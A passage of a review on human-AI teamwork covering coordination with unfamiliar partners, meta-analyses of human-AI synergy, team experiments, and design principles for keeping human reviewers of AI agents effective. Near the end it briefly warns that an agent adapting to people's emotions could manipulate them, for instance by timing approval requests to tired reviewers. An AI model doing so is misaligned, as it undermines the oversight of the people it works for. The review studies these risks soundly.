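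Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the agents did. The method also removes label-based conventions that people share. Left and right are mirror images, so an Other-Play agent that had to commit to a side in the corridor would get past people only half the time, while one that kept right, as most people there do, would do better. Newer work mostly uses these early methods as baselines.

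### What the score leaves out

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would like playing with Other-Play, which then had the best reported scores with unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to like it. Each of 29 adults played three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules, without knowing which was which.

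The scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot to the Other-Play agent. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. The 19 experienced players were much harsher about the Other-Play agent than the ten novices were. Experienced players have firm expectations about what a hint means, and one participant complained that the agent threw cards away after being given information about them.

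People did not always prefer the partner they scored higher with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored a total of 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

A joint score measures what a pair achieves, but not which player adapted to the other. The same 15 points can come from two players who understand each other's play or from a person who has given up on cooperating and works around a partner that does not adapt. Some participants reported little mental effort with the Other-Play agent because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred the agent that had practised with an imitation player to the one that had learned in a group, although deliveries with the two agents did not differ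 significantly.

Scores varied widely and only 29 people took part, so the experiment does not show that the two Hanabi agents were equally good. Preference alone is not a sufficient measure, because participants preferred a partner with which some people scored half as much. A hospital would need to know both how well staff and robots perform together and whether staff would keep using the robots.

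Researchers have since tried to better measure how people judge their partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment with 241 people in which the final Hanabi score predicted their preferences less well than measures such as how varied an agent's actions were. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, developed with data from 409 people, 94 of whom had played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents.

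### Standard partners and many kitchens

Experiments with live players are slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced standard bots to stand in for people. The researchers trained the bots to imitate the players in more than 147,000 Hanabi games from a website, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the bots but cannot download the bots, which makes it harder to tune an agent to their habits.

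The two-player bots' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time. That is fairly close, given that a Hanabi player often has several sensible moves. But the people on the website all followed a known family of conventions, so the bots represent keen hobbyists better than newcomers.

Another line of work varies the task instead of the partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent that had to work in any kitchen might learn general ways of coordinating that people would also use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different Overcooked kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, which can teach private habits, but a habit such as "always go clockwise" is useless in a kitchen without a circular path. Rival agents that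 had each trained in a single kitchen scored nothing on 100 new kitchens.

Eighty people then played in two kitchens that this agent had never seen. A rival that had trained in those kitchens scored highest, but people rated the many-kitchens agent as the better partner. It bumped into them less and got out of their way even when that lowered the score. People in the Hanabi experiment also preferred a partner that did not score highest.

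*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets similar variety by blocking some situations during training instead of building new kitchens, and reports good results with human partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to look at the same conspicuous objects as their partners. Strangers can agree on what stands out in a room without practice, but not on the meaning of "red".

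### Language models as partners

In Hayler and colleagues' tests, language models from early 2026 or before coordinated badly with strangers even in very simple games. By November 2026 this had changed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with programs written by others. The agents could test their drafts only in self-play, and the finished programs ran without the language model.

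In one kitchen of a harder Overcooked game, partners must work out a convention while they play. When agents from separate training runs were paired in that kitchen, the best of four older methods scored 6. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately scored 172 with each other. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Familiarity with the game is unlikely to explain these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and its programs still beat every older method.

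The instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, with a larger gap between their scores with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners.

Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with the bots that Dizdarević and colleagues had trained on human games, and with a rule-based bot that follows human players' conventions. The rule-based bot averages 21.05 points when it plays with copies of itself. Off-Belief Learning, the strongest older method in the table, keeps agents from developing private codes by making each agent interpret a partner's move as if it came from a fixed reference policy.

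| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, rules only | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with a description of the conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In the first row, the choice of $P$ makes the same agent look either nearly ready to work with people or hopeless. The third row is the most useful in practice, because people who already have conventions can write them down, as a ward's staff might for its new robots. For the last row, the researchers trained a network in self-play and rewarded it for choosing the same moves as the program.

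No live person took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. People also adapt during a game, which makes them harder to work with in some tasks. *NestRL* (2026) reports that an LLM agent always succeeded at a cooking task with partners that did not adapt. With adaptive partners who could all cook every recipe, it succeeded 89% of the time, since it could pick a recipe and let them follow. When the partners' abilities differed, it succeeded only 33% of the time, while an agent that had trained with adaptive partners succeeded 77% of the time.

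Conversation does not remove the difficulty. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs talked about the same ten abstract figures for 50 turns. Human pairs in such tasks usually shorten their descriptions, so that "the one like a skater with her arms out" might become "skater". In pairs of one person and one AI, people often proposed conventions that the AI did not adopt. A person would probably find it tiring to work with a partner who needs the full description every time.

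In office work, LLM agents have mostly avoided the problem by leaving coordination to the person. According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), many of them respond to instructions without actively inferring what their human partner intends as the work goes on. This suits someone who knows exactly what to ask for, but is less help to the temporary nurse, who does not yet know what the robots can do.

### From pairs to groups

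Carroll, Strouse, Hu, Siu, Jha and their colleagues all paired one person with one agent. Their results may not hold for larger groups, and the clearest warning comes from the Hanabi benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues, which has a three-player version:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with an imitation player | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
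| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty for unhuman moves | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with a description of the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |

The best method in the two-player column ranks fourth with three players, and the worst ranks first. The exact order is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting and the imitation methods had fewer three-player games to learn from. Off-Belief Learning, which led the two-player ranking with 21.04, is missing because no trained three-player version was available.

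Other tests are more encouraging, though they too used teams made up only of machines. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) introduces a method that beat Fictitious Co-Play in all 18 comparisons. These covered teams of two and three agents, with language models playing agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partners. Programs written by the coding agents also kept working well with the convention-following bot in games with three to five players.

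Private conventions are a bigger problem in larger groups. If each of $n$ agents has settled on left or right by chance, they all agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 50% for two agents, 25% for three and about 6% for five. A group of people who already share a convention could be easier to join than a single stranger, since an agent can watch how they work together before it acts. But if two people on a hospital ward work differently, an agent that adapts to one may get in the other's way.

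Copies of the same agent may share conventions that the people working with them don't know. Twelve robots on a ward, for example, could coordinate smoothly with each other while the nurse has to guess what they are doing. A test with two players can't detect this problem, and an average score for the whole group could still look good because most handoffs would be between robots.

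## Whether mixed teams outperform their parts

A mixed group can score well without needing all its members. A nurse and twelve robots may deliver more blood samples together than the nurse could alone, but the robots might have delivered just as many without him. To find out, researchers have to compare the team with the people alone and with the robots alone.

### Two yardsticks

Let $H$ be the person's score alone, $A$ the AI's score alone and $T$ their score together. Augmentation is $T - H$, how much better the person does with the AI than alone. Synergy is $T - \max(H, A)$, how much better the pair does than whichever of them scores higher alone.

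*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time. They were 14 points more accurate than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone (a synergy of −4 points).

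The same experiment had a bird-recognition task, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

Reports often give only augmentation because the researchers never tested the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 451 experiments on people working with generative AI, and only 54 of them included that test. Leaving it out is sometimes reasonable. If the law requires a pharmacist to sign for morphine, the hospital only needs to know whether he checks better with an agent's help. But people also did better with AI on the hotel reviews, and many readers would take that to mean the combination was the best choice.

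### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 paper is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results, or effect sizes, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

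The average augmentation was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The average synergy was −0.23, so on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Synergy averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes.

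Synergy depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. It averaged +0.46 where the person was better and −0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of those systems were classifiers and other AI that did not generate text or images, so the numbers describe an earlier generation. *AutoAnalysis* is an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the results, and the analysis reruns as papers appear. The run of 26 October 2026 shows the same pattern:

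| | 2024 analysis (mostly older AI) | 2026 analysis (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 74 | 420 |
| **Augmentation** | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| **Synergy** | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

Synergy looks worse in the newer experiments, but the two estimates are within each other's margin of error. Without the outlying experiments, the newer one shrinks to −0.20. Both synergy estimates may be slightly too low because the baseline is whichever score turned out better, which favours a score that was high partly by luck. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger effects.

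The agents' work is another source of error. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and the disagreements were over papers whose full text it could not get.

In the newer experiments, AI alone outperformed people alone mainly in decision tasks, while the two did about equally well in creation tasks. The AI's strength relative to people may therefore partly explain the 2024 difference between decision and creation tasks. If so, the advantage of creation tasks for mixed teams will fade as AI gets better at them. The update includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it probably provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

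The 2026 analysis also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell. The 2026 finding is only an association, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

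### Experiments on whole teams

Most of these experiments paired one person with one AI system for a short task. People in organisations usually work with colleagues, and some experiments have tested what an AI adds to a team or whether it can replace a colleague.

Procter & Gamble professionals who felt more enthusiastic with AI also did better work with it, according to *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 791 professionals, 776 of whom also completed the surveys about emotions. In a one-day online workshop in 2024, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the solutions without knowing the conditions.

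Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with a chatbot did about as well as two people without one, and adding a second person to someone with a chatbot barely raised average quality. Pairs with AI did produce more of the best solutions, with about 15% of theirs ranking in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without AI.

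All of these gains are augmentation, because nobody tested the chatbot alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the text it wrote, so it might have scored nearly as well without them. People may have contributed more by choosing which of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. But people did the choosing in all four conditions, so the result does not show that they choose better than an AI would. The ideas that AI users picked were still better on average, because their ideas were better overall.

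Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that, unlike a chatbot, could act without being asked. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Of these people, 1,258 worked with the agent, which was built on GPT-4o, and the rest worked in human pairs. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad.

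People working with an agent made 5.8 ads each, 50% more than the 3.9 made by each person working with another person. But human-agent teams made fewer ads per team, 5.8 against 7.6. As Ju and Aral acknowledge, no one in the experiment worked alone, so it measured neither augmentation nor synergy. If a person alone would have made 5.8 ads in 40 minutes, the agent added nothing to the number of ads.

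On a seven-point scale, raters scored the ad text from human-agent teams about 0.3 points higher and the images about 0.1 points lower. Their text also varied less from one ad to another. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or time spent reading the report. The teams made the ads in October 2024, and image models have improved since then, so images from human-agent teams may no longer score lower.

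Results also varied with how people talked to their partner. Among people working with an agent, those who sent a larger share of messages about the task made better ads. In human pairs, the more sociable ones made more ads. These are correlations, and people who know how to use AI may write to it differently and also make better ads for other reasons.

#### A stronger player and a weaker team

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) shows that an AI partner's ability alone is not enough to improve a human team, although AI researchers have, according to Qin (2025), long assumed that partners with human-like behaviour and superhuman ability will do so. In the experiment, people played a Nintendo game in which teams collect ingredients for a recipe. The trial was scheduled for October 2019 to February 2020 (AEA RCT Registry, 2019), before the current language models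 existed.

Kogut gives the details in an interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). The 110 two-person teams played 12 one-minute rounds, with two teams sharing a screen. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams. In solo play, the AI player had collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people had collected 6.4. If solo scores added up, the swap would have raised a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9, about 9%. Instead, teams with the AI player collected 8% fewer ingredients in the next round than teams that had kept both people.

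Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* reports that people on teams with an AI player became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into each other more. They also trusted the AI less and tried less hard, and 84% preferred a human partner. All-human teams that shared a screen with a mixed team also did worse at first.

Any new partner disrupts a team for a while, so the researchers also brought in new human players for comparison. Kogut says only the AI player's arrival also disrupted the neighbouring team. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, which suggests that adjustment caused much of the damage. Weaker players' teams suffered most, while the best players' teams collected slightly more with the AI than before. Kogut therefore advises companies to start by pairing AI with their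 most skilled workers. The result fits the 2024 meta-analysis, where synergy appeared when the person was better than the AI, but a video game is weak evidence for advice to companies.

None of the three experiments can show whether a team had synergy, because none tested the AI alone on the team's task:

| | One person | AI alone | Two people | Person and AI | Two people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
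| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ju and Aral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski | Solo rounds only | Solo rounds only | Yes | Yes | No |

### When the agents alone are stronger

Synergy is hard to achieve when the AI is the stronger partner, because the person has to know when to overrule it. Suppose their errors are unrelated, and the team is right whenever both would be right alone and wrong whenever both would be wrong. The outcome then depends on how the team handles cases where only one of them is right.

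In the hotel reviews, the person and the AI disagreed in 48% of cases. The AI was right in about seven out of ten of these disagreements, so a person who always deferred to it would have settled that many correctly. The overall accuracy of 69% implies that people actually settled only about six out of ten correctly. In the bird task, people would have settled about six out of ten disagreements correctly by always trusting themselves, and they actually settled nearly nine.

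In general, someone working with a stronger AI adds accuracy only by settling more than this share of the disputed cases correctly:

$$\frac{A(1-H)}{A(1-H) + H(1-A)}$$

If the AI's accuracy on hotel reviews rose from 73% to 95% and people's stayed at 55%, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right would rise from 69% to 94%, assuming their errors are independent. Even perfect judgement about which to trust would then raise accuracy less than three points above the AI's alone, because the person would be right and the AI wrong in only $0.55 \times 0.05 = 2.75\%$ of cases.

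Adding agents can further raise the accuracy the person needs on disputed cases. If three agents, each 73% accurate, make unrelated errors and vote, the majority is right 82% of the time, and the person must then settle 79% of disputed cases correctly. The increase would be smaller if the agents shared a model.

There is very little direct evidence about people working with several agents. Each mixed team in the three experiments had only one AI, and Ju and Aral mention teams with several agents only as something others could test. Such a test would need to compare the mixed team with the same agents working without the person, in their best arrangement. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team of agents can do worse than a single agent, so adding a person could seem to help only because the agents were badly organised.

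The two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem come closest to such a comparison, since a researcher steered the first team of agents and no researcher directed the second. The second team was much faster, but it built on some of the first team's work, so its speed does not show that the steering was useless. People made the basic choices for both proofs, so comparing them does not show the value of those choices.

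A person can still add something when the agents are better on average, provided the agents are not better at everything. The pharmacist who accepted an agent's answers only for routine prescriptions got six more out of 100 right than the agent alone, which did better than the pharmacist alone. This synergy came from dividing the cases by type in advance, so the pharmacist did not have to judge each answer.

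If the agent becomes better than the pharmacist at unusual prescriptions too, this division of work stops working. He may still know things that the agent does not, such as what a patient told him that morning, and telling the agent could help more than giving him the final decision. A pharmacist who no longer checks routine prescriptions also has more time to talk to patients, a benefit that a score for prescriptions doesn't measure.

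### Reasons that do not depend on the score

Wang and colleagues argue against letting agents work entirely alone, partly because people and agents have complementary strengths and should perform better together. They also cite ethics, law and accountability, especially in fields such as healthcare and aviation, where they hold that people must keep the final say.

If a hospital keeps the pharmacist because he makes the system more accurate, a well-run test showing negative synergy is a reason to change his role. If it keeps him because somebody must be accountable for a wrong dose, the same test only shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping him. For the hotel reviews, the loss was four correct answers in every hundred. With morphine, lost accuracy could kill patients, so the hospital needs to know how large the loss is even if it decides to accept it.

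One way to separate the two kinds is to ask whether the hospital would keep the pharmacist if the agents were proven safer without him. Some people who say yes may still be thinking about performance, because they expect someone who can lose a licence to take more care. That expectation can be tested too. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but this is weak evidence against it because they had little to lose.

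Accountability also requires more than a person's presence. A pharmacist who approves everything leaves the agents' accuracy unchanged, but he cannot explain the decisions and becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors he had little control over. If he uses his own judgment, he will sometimes overrule an agent that was right. To have someone answer for the decisions, a hospital must accept some of those errors or make him answerable for something he can control, such as the rules the agents follow.

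Consent is a separate matter because it belongs to the people a decision affects. A patient may accept an agent's decision after learning that it is more accurate, or may still want a person to decide. Even if a pharmacist is involved, the patient can't make that choice without being told how much the agent does. The agent's human colleagues have a similar interest. Ju and Aral told participants only afterwards whether their partner had been a person or an AI. Most of those paired with an agent had guessed correctly, but they had no chance to refuse the pairing.

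Some decisions, such as how much to spend to catch one more case of sepsis, also can't be scored until somebody decides what to count. An agent could calculate the cost of each option better than any doctor, but the hospital and its patients have a claim to the decision because they will live with the result.

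## Design principles and how well they are tested

A hospital that keeps a pharmacist working alongside its agents, whether for accuracy or accountability, still has to design the job so that the pharmacist can do it well. Researchers have published many principles for this but tested far fewer. Most of the published principles address a particular failure, such as a robot whose state nobody can see or a reviewer who approves everything.

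### Coactive design

Engineers often divide a task into parts and give each part to a person or a machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that this ignores how the parts affect each other, and that designers should start from interdependence instead. They call a dependence hard if the work cannot happen without help, and soft if help only makes it faster or more reliable. A robot without an arm needs a nurse to load it, which is a hard dependence. If the robot warns the nurse that the lift is broken, it saves him a walk, but he could reach the laboratory without the warning, so that dependence is soft. In their experience, great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependences.

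Supporting these relationships takes three properties:

- **Observability:** each partner can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's state, knowledge and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, and they cover most of the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues listed. Designers should aim for enough of each, because too much information can do as much harm as too little.

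To find out what is enough, a designer carries out an interdependence analysis. She breaks the task into subtasks and lists what each requires. She then rates how well each possible performer could do the subtask alone, and whether anyone else could make it possible, more reliable or more efficient. From the relationships she decides to support, she works out who must see, predict or change what. This is how the analysis might look for a hospital robot that takes blood samples to the laboratory:

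| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must see or be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load the right tubes** | The nurse | The robot, by comparing the labels with the order list | The robot must read the labels and the list. The nurse must see which tube is missing and be able to correct the list. |
| **Cross a busy corridor** | The robot, most of the time | Passers-by, by making room, and the dispatcher | Passers-by must see where the robot is about to go and be able to stop it. The dispatcher must see that it is stuck and be able to steer it. |
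| **Take the lift** | The robot, if the lift works | The dispatcher, by choosing another route, and the nurse, by carrying the tubes | The dispatcher must see why the robot is waiting and be able to reroute it. The nurse must hear of the delay early enough to go himself. |
| **Hand over the tubes** | The laboratory technician | The robot, by announcing when it will arrive | The technician must see the arrival time. The robot must detect that its box is empty before it leaves. |

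The first row shows what the hospital would have to add before a robot could notice the nurse's mistakes. This addition creates a new dependence. If a doctor cancels a test and nobody updates the list, the robot will report a missing tube that nobody needs. Johnson and colleagues describe the same effect with a guide dog. A blind person who relies on the dog to find the way needs a means of telling it where to go.

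A full analysis also repeats the table with other performers. If the nurse carries the tubes, the robot no longer has to deal with the corridor or the lift, but it has to learn that the tubes have arrived, or it will come back for them.

The main evidence for the method comes from a 2013 contest run by DARPA, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose and turn on the water. Johnson and colleagues' team used the method to design its system and won with 52 of 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39.

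The team first tried to automate picking up the hose. This often failed because the robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then split the script into steps that the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip. Eight of the 50 scripts in the contest's hose tasks still failed, but the operator recovered from all eight. The contest was not a controlled test, because the winners had also put a lot of work into reliable walking and nobody ran the same robot with a different interface.

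Robot engineers still use the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) analyses how an operator and a humanoid robot depend on each other when the robot opens a door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its supervision interfaces on the same ideas. These papers are evidence that engineers find the method useful, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

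### Guidelines for teams with LLM agents

Coactive design is mainly for the people who build the machine and its interface, but some failures begin elsewhere, for example in a hospital that never trains its nurses to work with agents. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) therefore addresses its 24 guidelines to four parties: the agent, the people who work with it, the designer who puts the team together, and the organisation around them. Developers can train an agent to follow a guideline or write the guideline into its instructions.

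The guidelines cover a team's early stages, its active collaboration and the completion of its work. Two further groups, on continuous learning and on people's feelings and relationships, apply throughout. In the hospital, some of them would mean the following:

- Before the work starts, the hospital trains its staff, and the agent tells its partners what it can and cannot do. A temporary nurse would learn on her first shift that the robots cannot carry a tray of open cups.
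- During the work, the agent names its sources and marks what it is unsure of. People use prompts to check its output, for instance by asking which supplier's price list it could not open. If an agent strays from the team's goals, the team corrects its course.
- When the work ends, the team records what it has learned. One expert who liked this idea warned that people tend to write very bad documentation.
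- Throughout, the hospital audits its teams periodically, and the agent adapts to people's emotional needs "when appropriate".

Yurrita and colleagues first held a workshop where 15 experts on AI and its users watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and discussed what would make it a good teammate. The researchers then extracted 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping, from 93 papers. They combined these with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines.

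Ten other experts applied the guidelines to stories in which a person's work with an agent goes wrong, and rated how clear and relevant the guidelines were. The researchers discarded one expert's answers, which became noticeably worse partway through the hour-long survey, possibly from fatigue. They also merged overlapping guidelines, leaving 24. The experts found the guidelines relevant to a coding assistant and a legal assistant but were less sure about a travel assistant. One asked, "Who is the team here?"

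All 25 experts worked at universities. Most of the papers reviewed were about people working with language models more generally, because there was little research on LLM agents. The ratings can show whether experts understand the guidelines and consider them useful, but nobody has yet compared teams that follow the guidelines with teams that do not.

### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for people who have to approve or monitor an agent's work and who may get tired, lose track of what is happening or lose their skills. The remedies change either the interface or the working day. The position paper that proposes them draws on older research but does not test them.

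**Friction** is a deliberate extra step that makes a person think before approving. The pharmacist might enter the dose he expects before the screen shows the agent's, or state what assumption his approval depends on.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested steps of this kind in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who had to take such a step relied too much on the AI less often than those who saw only simple explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so friction may do least for reviewers who are least inclined to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three kinds of friction failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in another experiment, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

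Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely resembles approving an agent's work, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

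People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered changes, but no version of the extra step differed significantly from having none. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the order of the versions, with looking for assumptions more than halving the odds of a correct judgement compared with no extra step. It also reverses which tasks were hardest, so it may have mistakenly predicted errors instead of correct answers. If so, looking for assumptions helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

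**Help in regaining awareness** is for people who have stopped following the work. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. For the pharmacist, one screen would show the morphine deliveries at nine, eleven and one o'clock, with their total.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Someone who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training. If an alert pharmacist catches 80% of planted errors and a tired one 30%, the alert one misses three in a row with probability $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ and the tired one $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$. Three misses in a row are therefore a strong sign of trouble. The system would have to hold back any order with a planted error, even if the pharmacist approved it.

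Showing people what they missed might also help them directly. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and fixed 51% in the second half. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain the gain. Participants' confidence stayed about the same.

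Software could also monitor reviewers continuously, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each request while approving just as many. But in the Python experiment, participants typed nothing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 43% where they missed it, so typing would have been a misleading measure of attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being monitored may also learn to wait before clicking.

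**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. A 1996 flight-simulator study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gives some support for a version of this. People who monitored an automated system noticed few of its failures, but they noticed significantly more after doing the task by hand for ten minutes. The sessions were short, and the system was much simpler than an LLM agent.

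**Unaided practice** is meant to preserve the skills that reviewing requires, but it can reduce accuracy. In the earlier prescription example, every ten routine cases that the pharmacist handled alone would add about one error. He could avoid most of these errors by recording his own judgement before seeing the agent's answer. No long-term study has tested whether unaided practice keeps people able to oversee LLM agents.

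### People who never joined

A visitor in the corridor has no training and no screen, so most of these principles do not help her. She needs to be able to tell what a robot is about to do, stop it, and reach someone responsible if it gets stuck.

For the first of these, it matters how the robot moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it. A robot that is going to turn left at the end of a corridor may move predictably by going straight until the corner, but it moves legibly if it drifts left early. Visitors don't know where the robots are going, so they need legible motion. The small corridor experiments by Hart and colleagues suggest that the choice of signal matters too.

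A machine should also obey human signals, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and police officers in 2026 showed. A hospital could let anyone stop a robot but only staff redirect it, because a needless stop causes a short delay, while a robot that took directions from any stranger could lose a box of morphine. Stopping is not always safe, though, for instance on a freeway during a police traffic break. The support for this principle comes from incidents and reasoning, not experiments.

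A stuck robot needs to show that it is stuck and display a phone number for someone who can move it. Yu and colleagues ran a campus experiment in which a delivery robot asked passers-by for help, but they did not test a contact number. A number would help only if the person who answers has time, unlike a dispatcher who is already handling as many robots as she can.

### Where the principles conflict

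Observability can overload people. One of Yurrita and colleagues' workshop experts did not want an explanation "for every click". Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, but they also felt lost when a display left out the process. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task oneself. This suggests that an agent should show whatever makes its answer easier to check. For a supplier's price, a link to the price list is better than a paragraph on how the agent searched. After experts warned that explanations could encourage overreliance, Yurrita and colleagues changed their guideline to ask for "information" to verify the output instead of "explanations".

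Friction slows review. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an extra step takes 30 seconds and raises the share of harmful requests that the pharmacist refuses by 20 percentage points. He then stops one more harmful request for every 5,000 requests he reviews, which takes about 42 extra hours. That is worthwhile to stop a lethal dose of morphine but not a wrong load of linen. If a rule could limit the extra step to a tenth of the requests without missing any harmful ones, the extra time would fall to about four hours. *Agent-Native Applications* describes two ways to select requests for review. Designers can name the actions that always need review, and the orchestrator can ask for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

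An agent that adapts to people's emotions can also manipulate them. Experts questioned whether agents should have emotional intelligence, and Yurrita and colleagues responded by adding "when appropriate". That leaves the decision to whoever builds the agent. A stricter rule would let the agent use signs of tiredness only to reduce a person's workload, for example by passing requests to a colleague, and never to choose when to ask for approval.

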